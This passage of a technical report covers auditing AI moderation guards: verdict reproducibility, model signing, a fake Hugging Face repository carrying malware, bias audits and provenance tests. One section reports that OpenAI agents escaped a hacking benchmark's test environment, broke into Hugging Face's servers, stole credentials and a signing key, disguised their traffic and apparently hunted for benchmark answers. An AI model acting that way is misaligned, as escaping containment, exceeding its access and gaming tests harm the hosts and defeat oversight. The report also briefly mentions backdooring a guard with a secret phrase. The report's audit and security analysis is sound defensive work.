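0.4^(1/0.6) / (0.4^(1/0.6) + 0.6^(1/0.6)) ≈ 0.34,

so the same prompt gets flagged about one time in three. For an obviously harmless prompt, with a 1% probability of "unsafe", the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. Users can set the temperature to zero, but only if they know they need to.

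Compression also changes some answers because it stores each weight with fewer bits, and so less precisely. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) measured this effect on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Llama Guard 3.

| Version | Memory | Accuracy | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 14.8 GB | 77.3% | – |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 8.3 GB | 77.1% | 1.09% |
| 4-bit, mixed precision (Q4_K) | 5.2 GB | 77.1% | 2.72% |
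| 4-bit, uniform (Q4_0) | 4.9 GB | 77.2% | 4.08% |
| 2-bit, mixed precision (Q2_K) | 3.6 GB | 74.6% | 10.72% |

As with retrained guards, accuracy stays similar even though many answers change. The two 4-bit versions are almost equally accurate, but one flips about 50% more answers than the other, so "4-bit" doesn't describe a file precisely enough.

The flips are most likely where the model was nearly undecided. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a small encoder that chooses between options, and measured its margin *m*, the log-probability of its original choice minus that of the best alternative. After compression, the margin was roughly

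m′ ≈ c·m + b,

with *c* close to 1. The shift *b* was only −0.02 at 8 bits but −1.23 at 3 bits. With two options, a margin of 1.23 corresponds to a probability of 77%, so at 3 bits, choices that the model originally made with less confidence than that tend to flip. Individual results vary widely, since the formula explains only 39% of the variation at 3 bits.

Neither experiment tested a guard. Cruz Filho and colleagues did compress one and found a small drop in F1, but they don't report how many verdicts changed. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested three small chat models and found that the number of bits per weight didn't predict whether a compressed copy would refuse different requests from the original. The study recommends comparing each copy with its original, which is sensible advice for guards too. Meta offers Llama Guard 3 1B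 in an ordinary version and one pruned and compressed for phones.

Finally, a verdict can depend on other people's prompts. Servers process prompts in batches, and a batch's composition can affect how the hardware rounds its sums. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) had the chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B answer 520 harmful requests twice, with the batches in a different order. At 16 bits, 99% of its replies were identical, but at 8 bits only 81% were. A one-word verdict should be much more stable, because an early difference in a chat reply can alter all the later words. Guards that write out their reasoning are more like the chat model in this respect.

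The software version also belongs on this list. When Meta released Llama Guard 4, Hugging Face told users to install a preview release of its transformers library to run it. An operator who later upgrades the library runs the same weights with different code.

### One policy in two wordings

For a policy-reading guard, the policy text is part of the version. Consider an invented rule for a hobby forum:

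- "Flag instructions for opening a lock without its key, unless the writer is a locksmith describing their own work."
- "Exception: locksmiths describing their own work. Rule: flag instructions for opening a lock without its key."

Both wordings prohibit and permit the same posts, so a reliable guard should give the same verdicts under either. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this kind of rewording on general language models that judge whether an AI agent's actions comply with a safety policy. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, exceptions and strictness. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times at a temperature of zero to measure how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

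| Judge | Verdicts that differ between identical runs | Extra changes when exceptions move to the front | Changes from a strict to a lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

In tests by Weng and colleagues, relaxing the policy changed at least five times as many verdicts as moving its exceptions. The policy's meaning clearly matters most, so these figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". Still, an operator would be right to worry if tidying up a policy changed one verdict in 15. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the test, showed no extra changes from rewording, so better models may solve part of the problem.

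A changed verdict can be better than the original. In one case, an agent correctly refused an illegal request, and the judge labelled its behaviour unsafe under the original wording and safe under the new one. Weng and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of the judge, but the second verdict seems correct.

Even a version number in the policy can change a guard model's verdict. When the researchers added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version tags and audit dates, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those changes are probably ordinary variation between runs. Operators can avoid the risk by keeping the version number in a separate file.

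*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) is more reassuring. It gave two general models increasingly detailed versions of a policy, and one model kept the same verdict throughout on 95% of random posts and the other on 96%. Many random posts are easy cases, so these figures are weak evidence about borderline ones. None of these experiments used a dedicated policy-reading guard such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Weng and colleagues also found that the most stable of their four small judges under one policy was the least stable under another. Operators therefore need to test their own guard with their own policy.

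The record of a verdict should also include the text sent to the guard. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 accepts criteria written by the user, and *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes a program that stores policies in one format and converts them into the guard's format. Updating the converter can change the prompt even if the stored policy stays the same. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the record should also include the reasoning effort, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists as low, medium or high.

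### Hosted services

An operator who sends content to somebody else's server usually can't inspect the model's weights or keep them from changing. Perspective API, developed by Jigsaw, is the clearest example of the consequences. Jigsaw announced changes only in an online group, and said it couldn't cover every update there. Retraining nearly halved the number of prompts labelled toxic in one collection. It also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark, although the models' outputs were the same.

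In early December 2026, Perspective API is in its last weeks of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and higher usage limits in February, and it offers no help moving to another tool. After 31 December, publishers will need a new way to score comments, and researchers won't be able to check published scores or add new models to old benchmarks on the same terms. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't be used to score new comments or recover the versions of Perspective that earlier studies used.

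OpenAI's moderation service is still available, but researchers often use the name "omni-moderation-latest", which refers to whichever version is current. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) points out that users can see the service's categories and scores but not its decision boundary. A paper that gives only this name and a threshold doesn't identify which version produced its results.

Hosting companies also withdraw open-weight guards. LLM Gateway's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page still shows a price and the word "stable", but marks the model as deactivated since 29 March 2026. Customers can download the weights and run them elsewhere, but they would need to know the host's template, precision and other settings to get the same verdicts.

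### The record of a single verdict

A third party needs more than the guard's name and the message to repeat a verdict. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records some of the other details, including the model version, the number of runs and the rule for reading the output. That rule matters when a model returns malformed answers. Gemini 3 Flash often did so after a rewording, and counting those answers as changed verdicts raised its rate of extra changes from 7.6% to 26.6%.

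For a guard that an operator runs itself, the full record would look like this.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Repository name and full revision hash, plus those of the base model if the guard is an adapter |
| File | Exact file name, number format and fingerprint, especially for a compressed copy |
| Input | The complete prompt after the software has filled in the template, categories or policy and cut any excess |
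| Generation settings | Temperature, random seed, output limit and reasoning effort |
| Software and hardware | Versions of the serving program and its libraries, processor type, and the size and contents of the batch |
| Output | The guard's full answer and its score |
| Decision rule | Threshold, treatment of labels such as "controversial", and treatment of malformed answers |

The input is the hardest item to share because it may contain a private message. An operator can instead publish a hash of the message and give the text only to an auditor, who can use the hash to confirm that the guard judged that text. If the guard is a hosted service, the operator can record the date, request and response, but nobody can reproduce the verdict once the provider changes or shuts down the model.

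Comparing the scores helps explain why a repeated run gave a different verdict. With a threshold of 0.5, if the original run scored 0.501 and the new one scores 0.499, rounding is enough to explain the change. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.10, the auditor should look for a different template, file or policy.

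## How can a user check that a downloaded model is genuine?

A file's fingerprint shows whether the file has changed since somebody recorded the fingerprint, but not whether the file came from the right developer. To check that, a user has to know which account, web page or cryptographic key belongs to the developer. This matters because attackers published malware disguised as an OpenAI model on Hugging Face in May 2026, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems that July.

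### The fake Privacy Filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). This small model marks names, addresses, passwords and other private details in eight categories so that other software can mask them. Like an encoder guard, it reads the text in one pass. According to OpenAI's announcement, it has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active. People can run it on their own computers under the Apache 2.0 licence.

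The genuine repository is openai/privacy-filter, but attackers set up another named Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that they copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. They also added a loader script and an instruction to run it. The script displayed fake training output while it installed a program that stole passwords and other credentials from Windows computers.

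The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that identified it on 7 May, believes the attackers inflated both figures. Its evidence is stronger for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the fake had names in one of two patterns that suggest automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* attributes only a portion of them to the attackers. The number of victims is unknown.

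Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account with a nearly identical loader. Several of the repository names included the name of a well-known model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

### Checks that would have caught it

Users could have identified the fake by its account name, "Open-OSS". The name may have looked plausible because OpenAI uses "oss" in the names of its open models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. The link in OpenAI's announcement led to OpenAI's own account, but users who searched for "privacy-filter" or browsed the trending list could have chosen either repository.

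The extra script was another warning sign, and a user who compared the two repositories' file lists would have noticed it. Some genuine models come with their own code, so a script doesn't prove that a repository is malicious. It is still a good reason to read the code before running it, or to try it on an isolated machine with no saved passwords.

Most of the other signs people use would have misled them. The model card described a real model accurately, the documentation link worked, and the download count was higher than most genuine guard models ever reach in a day. Automatic scanning didn't help either. The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face* attributes this to scanners mostly checking weight files, while the attackers put the malicious code in ordinary scripts.

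### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. They escaped from the test environment and, Hugging Face believes, went looking for the benchmark's solutions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

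According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to at least one group of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had also found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Such credentials are a particular danger to people who download guards, because someone who has a developer's credentials can replace the developer's files and the change will look like a normal update.

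Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company was more definite in a detailed timeline on 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). According to the timeline, no customer-facing models were affected, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to be connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark.

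This finding rests largely on logs. Hugging Face's investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with the platform's logs. They reconstructed about 17,600 actions but may have missed some. The agents had also disguised much of their traffic. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators found after working out the encoding. The absence of suspicious entries is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the logs were complete and unencoded.

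Hugging Face checked its own software more directly, by comparing the hashes of its published packages and container images (bundles of software that servers run) with the expected values. They matched. The 16 July disclosure doesn't mention a similar comparison for the millions of files that users have uploaded.

noze also reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches in the company's code, although the agents had obtained write access. OpenAI's later report describes an agent that changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which started an automated job. The change never reached a release. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI adds that the branch no longer exists, but a review of the branches that remain can miss a deleted one.

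When noze published its summary, no independent forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's account. OpenAI has since hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings of its own investigation. The finding about public models is still plausible, since agents looking for benchmark answers had little reason to alter a guard. Users can also test the finding for any guard they downloaded before July by comparing the hash of their old weight file with that of the current one. If the hashes match, the file has not changed.

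### Weight formats that cannot run code

Developers have traditionally saved many models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and an attacker can include instructions that run other programs, so just opening the file may install malware.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to prevent this. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, and everything after the header is numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory without executing anything from the file.

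The format protects users only from code in the weight file. It wouldn't have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, whose malware came from a separate script. Prompt templates can be risky too, because many are small programs that the serving software runs to assemble the prompt. One of the two weaknesses that let the agents into Hugging Face involved a template in a dataset's configuration.

A safe file format also doesn't guarantee safe weights. An attacker could retrain a guard model to classify as safe any message that contains a secret phrase, then save it as a valid safetensors file.

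### File hashes

SHA-256, the usual method for computing a file's fingerprint, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a hash. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two files' hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

An attacker who controls a download page can publish a malicious file along with its hash, and the two will match. The expected hash is therefore useful only if it comes from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as the developer's own website, an auditor's report or the user's earlier records. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter doesn't include a hash.

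Users also need to check every file they run. If the attackers had put OpenAI's genuine weights in their repository, the weight file's hash would have matched OpenAI's, and the loader would still have installed malware. A revision hash, which identifies the state of a whole repository, doesn't solve this problem, because a fake repository has revision hashes too.

### Model signatures

A model signature connects the hashes to a publisher. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. Its signing program lists the model's files and their hashes in a manifest *M* and computes the signature

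σ = Sign(private key, M).

After downloading the model, the user's program recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and runs

Verify(public key, M, σ).

Verification succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) present it on behalf of Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. One signature covers all the listed files, so verification fails if the weights, a configuration file or a prompt template has been changed. This is especially useful for guard models, because a small change to a template can change their verdicts. The signature is in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage their models.

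OpenSSF (2025) supports several types of key, which differ in how users find out who owns them. A large company can issue keys through its existing certificate system. Anyone can create a self-signed certificate with "OpenAI" in the name field, so a self-signed certificate reliably identifies the signer only if the user got it from a source they trust.

Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign models without managing a long-term key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. It also records the signature in a public log. To verify the model, the user has to specify the identity they expect, as in the sample command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The people behind Open-OSS could have produced a valid signature for their repository with their own account. Verification would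 have failed only if the user knew OpenAI's signing identity and checked the signature against it.

A signature also can't show that a model is genuine if someone has stolen the private key. During the July incident, the agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal servers and used it to create administrator passes, which the server accepted. That key signed access passes rather than models, but someone who stole a guard developer's key could likewise sign a malicious guard in the developer's name. Temporary keys reduce that risk, though an attacker could still take over the publisher's account.

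The table compares the three kinds of protection.

| Problem | Safe weight format | Hashes from a trusted source | Signature checked against the developer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake repository with an added script | No protection | Detected if the user compares all files | Detected if the tool rejects unlisted files |
| Malicious code in the weight file | Prevented | Detected | Detected, unless the developer signed that file |
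| Weights replaced by someone with a stolen password | No protection | Detected | Detected, unless the thief can also sign |
| Guard trained on wrong labels | No protection | Not detected | Not detected |

A signature shows who published a guard's files and that nobody has altered them since, but not how good the labels were. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore slightly overstates what verification does when it says that it confirms a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". For example, NVIDIA later had to fix the prompt template of its first Aegis guard. If NVIDIA had signed the original release, the faulty template would have passed verification.

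Verifying a model's signature doesn't show a user how its training data was labeled. For example, OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on public and synthetic data, and used a model to help fill in labels missing from the public data. The announcement doesn't name that model or give the number of labels it added.

### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the clearest example of a guard developer that signs its models. It states on its developer site that it signs each model version using the OpenSSF standard. This is a general policy, so users of a Nemotron guard still need to check that their copy has a signature, especially if they downloaded it from another company's site.

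Some model hubs have adopted signing too. In April 2025, Google (2025) was still planning to build signing into the upload process. By July, NVIDIA's NGC hub and Google's Kaggle had built it in, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Some models on those hubs may still be unsigned, possibly including Google's own guard, ShieldGemma. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, which the company distributes through Hugging Face and GitHub, mentions no signature.

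For other guards, users can look beside the weights for a signature file, which Sigstore's tool names "model.sig" by default. If the developer doesn't provide a signature there or elsewhere, there is nothing to verify.

A signature protects a guard model only if someone checks it. With Sigstore's tool, the user does this by running a separate command after the download. In April 2025, Google described automatic signing and verification by machine-learning software as a future goal. It is safer to assume that a download program doesn't verify signatures unless its documentation says it does. Sigstore's tool may also change, since the package page for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) classifies it as alpha software.

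### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components and sources. Software companies use these lists, for instance, to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software-security non-profit OWASP. Both can describe AI models. SPDX can record which datasets a developer used to train or test a model, and CycloneDX can include a model card.

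A guard's bill of materials could list the base model and its revision hash, the training datasets with their versions and licences, and any teacher model. Suppose an operator runs five guards, and researchers discover that someone planted misleading examples in a public dataset. If every guard had a complete bill of materials, the operator could find the affected ones with one search instead of reading every model card and technical report.

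The developer still has to disclose the information. Górski and colleagues could easily produce a useful list for Baszta, but a list for Shieldstral would have a large gap unless Mistral named its public datasets.

A bill of materials is not proof by itself, because the developer writes it and can leave things out. Adding a hash for each dataset lets outsiders confirm that they have the listed version, but not that the developer trained on it. If the developer signs the list, users at least know who is responsible for its claims.

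### Signed training records

A training program can create a stronger record by documenting its own inputs and output. Before training, it computes hashes of the base model, the data and the code. When training ends, it computes the hash of the finished weights and combines everything in one record,

R = (H(base), H(data), H(code), settings, H(weights)),

where *H* is the hash function. It then signs *R*. Users can compare the last hash with the file they downloaded, and an auditor with access to the data can check the data hash.

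Developers who can't publish their training data could still publish a hash of it. The hash of a large corpus reveals practically nothing about the texts in it, but it would prevent the developer from later passing off a cleaner corpus to an auditor as the original.

A developer that runs the training and holds the signing key could train on one corpus and sign a record containing the hash of another. A record signed by an independent service that ran the training would be harder to fake. Repeating the training and getting identical weights would be even better evidence, but that requires the training to be exactly reproducible.

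In April 2025, Google said it planned to extend signing to datasets and then, as a long-term aim, build tamper-proof records that both people and software could read, partly so that developers could respond to a compromise faster. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sets out the same aim and defines maturity levels for adopting model signing.

No guard developer seems to publish a signed training record yet. Even a basic record would show which of the two conflicting counts of the smaller HaloGuard's training sequences is right. An auditor would still have to read the sequences to judge whether their labels are correct.

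## What can an outsider audit without the training data?

Anyone who can run a guard model can measure its error rate on their own content and check whether its verdicts change with a message's dialect or the group it mentions. The weights also give good evidence of which base model the developer started from, but they reveal much less about teacher models and training datasets. Tests may never uncover deliberately planted behaviour.

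### Testing a guard on the user's own content

An operator should start with a random sample of its own traffic, collected over several weeks so that one news event doesn't dominate. At least two people should then label each message under the operator's policy before seeing the guard's verdicts, because people tend to accept a suggested answer.

Suppose the guard catches all 300 harmful messages in the sample. If its true miss rate is *m*, the chance of this happening is (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

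m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01,

so the operator can be 95% confident that the guard misses no more than about 1% of harmful messages. Three misses in 300 would raise the limit to about 2.6%. Both limits apply only to the traffic that the operator sampled. A perfect score on 300 prompts from a public benchmark doesn't limit the miss rate on a gaming forum.

If 1% of traffic is harmful, the operator has to label a random sample of about 30,000 messages to collect 300 harmful ones. Precision also falls when harm is rare. Here are the expected results for 10,000 messages if the guard has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

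| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

Only 75 of the 570 flags, about 13%, are correct. Staff who review every flag would read six to seven harmless messages for each harmful one.

Precision is easy to measure, because staff can label all 570 flagged messages. Recall is harder, since the 25 misses are scattered among 9,430 passed messages, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three. If the guard returns a score, the operator can label more of the messages that scored just below the threshold and then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 430 passed messages scored between 0.2 and 0.5. Staff label them all and find 15 misses. They also label 900 of the other 9,000 and find one miss, which counts as ten because they labeled only a tenth of that group.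 The estimate is 25 misses, but it's rough, since finding two misses instead of one in the second group would raise it to 35.

To choose a threshold, the operator can split the labelled sample in half. If the first half contains 1,000 harmless messages and the target false-positive rate is 1%, the operator picks the threshold that exactly ten of those messages score above. The operator then measures recall and the false-positive rate on the second half, because a threshold chosen on one set of messages partly fits random variation in that set.

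An organisation without much traffic can write its own test cases. *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes an evaluation that used 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum, in languages including English and Farsi. Cases like these test the situations that matter most to the organisation. But they aren't a random sample of real traffic, so the 95% calculation doesn't apply to them.

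### Functional tests and matched pairs

A single score can hide a specific weakness, so *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests hate-speech detectors on 29 separate functions. The team chose these by reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups. One function is to pass a message that quotes hate speech in order to condemn it. A detector that fails most tests of this function has a clear fault, even if its overall F1 is high.

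Many of the tests also work as matched pairs, two messages that differ in only one feature. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) counts 421 HateCheck templates that are worded identically for seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, and have the same correct label for each. If a guard flags a sentence about one group but passes it for another, the group's name must have caused the difference. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so developers may have trained on it, which makes a good result less informative than a bad one.

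A paired test counts only the pairs where the guard's verdicts differ. Suppose an auditor runs 400 harmless messages, each in standard English and in a dialect, and the guard flags only one of the two versions in 40 pairs. If dialect made no difference, the flagged version would be the dialect one in about 20 of those pairs. A split of 30 to 10 or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

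*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used this design to test filters for image generators. A language model rewrote 4,616 prompts in five English dialects, which produced 23,080 pairs. One of the filters, a small open classifier called NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to about 8% for Jamaican English, so the filter doesn't penalise every dialect.

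Unusual spelling alone might have caused the gap, so the researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until the typos had changed the text as much as the dialect had, as measured by a text-encoding model. The effects of dialect and typos differed by up to 28.3 points, almost the same as the largest dialect effect, so typos seem to explain almost none of it. Retraining the same type of classifier on equal amounts of each variety removed the gap, which suggests that unbalanced training data caused the original fault and that an outsider may be able to repair it without that data. The study's main weakness is that a language model wrote the dialect prompts, and real speakers may write differently.

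These results are consistent with earlier findings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews studies from 2018 and 2019 in which classifiers learned from their training data to associate African American English, or the names of identity groups, with toxicity.

### Bias audits of open guards

Larger guards show similar gaps, but the evidence on their cause is weaker. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guards with 7 or 8 billion parameters on sentences from the web. The table shows how often each guard flagged sentences that mention each group.

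| Guard | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers used sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and partly because they counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. The sentences about women and men also aren't matched pairs. A simple blocklist of sexual terms flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women and 47.3% of those about men, so the two sets differ in content. That difference, rather than the mention of women, may explain some of the gap in the guards' rates. Swapping the group names in the same sentences and rerunning the guards would separate the two explanations.

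Two annotators then reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. This is not a false-alarm rate, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the annotators whether to remove each sentence from a training corpus, not whether it broke a guard's policy.

*Policy Over Purpose* tests a harder distinction, between slurs used as insults and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use in a set of 300 social media posts, along with nearly all the insults. A platform that used it to moderate such posts would silence the people it meant to protect. But WildGuard's developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, not for standalone posts. WildGuard also received only the text, whereas the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to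 the group.

The same audit shows how a user can correct a guard that accepts a written policy. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate its hate policy, its F1 for recognising such language rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for insults, so the guard may miss more abuse. WildGuard has no policy text to edit, so an operator would have to train it further.

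Outsiders can also measure how guard performance varies by language. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that dedicated guards did worse than general language models on prompts in African languages, because they refused too much or missed harm. Outsiders can audit closed services in the same way. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they flagged too much counter-speech and missed hate speech that named no group.

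### A biology test outside the guards' domain

A guard that does well on general content can still fail in a specialist field. Days after Mistral released Shieldstral, the company LatchBio tested it and five other open guards on 73 biology tasks, 33 dangerous and 40 legitimate. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* gives these results for four of the six guards.

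| Guard | Dangerous tasks caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | More than half |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

None of these guards separates threats from legitimate tasks well. Llama Guard 4 catches the most threats, but it also refuses 22 of the 40 legitimate tasks. With so few tasks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 59% to 87%, and its refusal rate on legitimate tasks from 40% to 69%. These ranges overlap, so the test is weak evidence that the guard can tell dangerous biology from ordinary research.

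Shieldstral gave legitimate tasks a higher average danger score than threats, even though it had received a biosecurity policy. Its AUROC was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. It is safer to conclude that the scores carried no useful information on these tasks than that the ranking is backwards, as LatchBio concludes. With 73 tasks, a useless classifier would have an AUROC at least this far from 0.5 about one time in five.

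The guards' reasons were also poor. Across repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times to legitimate research and three times to threats. It caught most of the threats under "code interpreter abuse", apparently because the requests contained scripts or data files. Several guards refused work on vaccines, diagnostics or disease control, and LatchBio suspects that they react to the names of well-known diseases.

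The tasks are very different from these guards' usual inputs. Many of the dangerous ones are worded to hide their purpose, and the prompts include long stretches of genetic data, which sometimes made WildGuard repeat meaningless text instead of giving a verdict. LatchBio acknowledges the mismatch but argues that developers should test for biological threats anyway. The results show that a biology company shouldn't rely on a general moderation score, and that an outsider can discover this with 73 well-chosen tasks and no access to the training data. They are weak evidence of how the guards handle hate speech or fraud.

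### Inferring the base model

Users sometimes need to know a guard's base model to check its licence or to find out whether the guard inherits a known flaw. Some developers, such as Wang and Li, don't name the base model.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, infer the parent from a model's outputs. They give two models the same *T* random prompts and compute

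μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T.

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the suspect with several control models. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the proposed parent significantly more often than with any control. On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true ones. Many guards are in this size range, but a guard that answers "safe" to nearly everything may agree with its parent no more often than with an unrelated model.

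Comparing weights avoids this problem. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, use a fingerprint that survives further training and compression. For each block of layers, they multiply the weight matrices to get a square matrix *M* with *d* rows, and then compute

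R = M − (tr(M)/d) · I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries and *I* is the identity matrix. The subtraction removes a pattern that all trained models of this type share. What remains is specific to one training run, and the score is the average similarity of the two models' *R* matrices. It is close to 1 for related models and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

This score separated related from unrelated models perfectly in two tests of 52 and 45 pairs, though the models were very small. The cut-off is the highest score among *n* unrelated models, which guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most 1/(*n* + 1), or one in eight with seven unrelated models. The method also requires both models to have the same number and width of layers, and it doesn't show which model came first.

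Shared training data can make it harder to identify a common base by comparing models' factual knowledge. *TokenPrint* (2026) gives models 250 factual prompts and compares the words that their late layers favour. Models trained separately on identical data had a similarity of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models with a common base. In one test on five distilled models, the method ranked the right base first for one model and second for the other four, an average rank of 1.8.

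### Inferring the teacher

A student model trained from scratch on a teacher's answers inherits none of the teacher's weights, so Thakur and Khoury's fingerprint classifies the two as unrelated. An outsider has to look for evidence of the link in how the models behave.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask whether training made a student more likely to write what a particular teacher writes. They collect answers from each candidate teacher and compute

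f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S,

where ℓ_S is the student's average loss on an answer and ℓ_R is the loss of a reference model, such as an earlier checkpoint of the student. The teacher with the highest score is the likely source. In controlled experiments with four candidates, this identified the right teacher for all 19 students. Using the student's loss alone identified it for only two.

The students in those experiments learned to write long answers to mathematical problems. A typical guard learns to write "safe" or "unsafe", and those words look the same from every teacher. Other methods also need longer text, because a one-word verdict has no grammar to compare. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students copy their teachers' grammatical patterns, and *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) looks for such patterns without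 a reference model. These methods might work on guards like GuardReasoner, which write out their reasoning.

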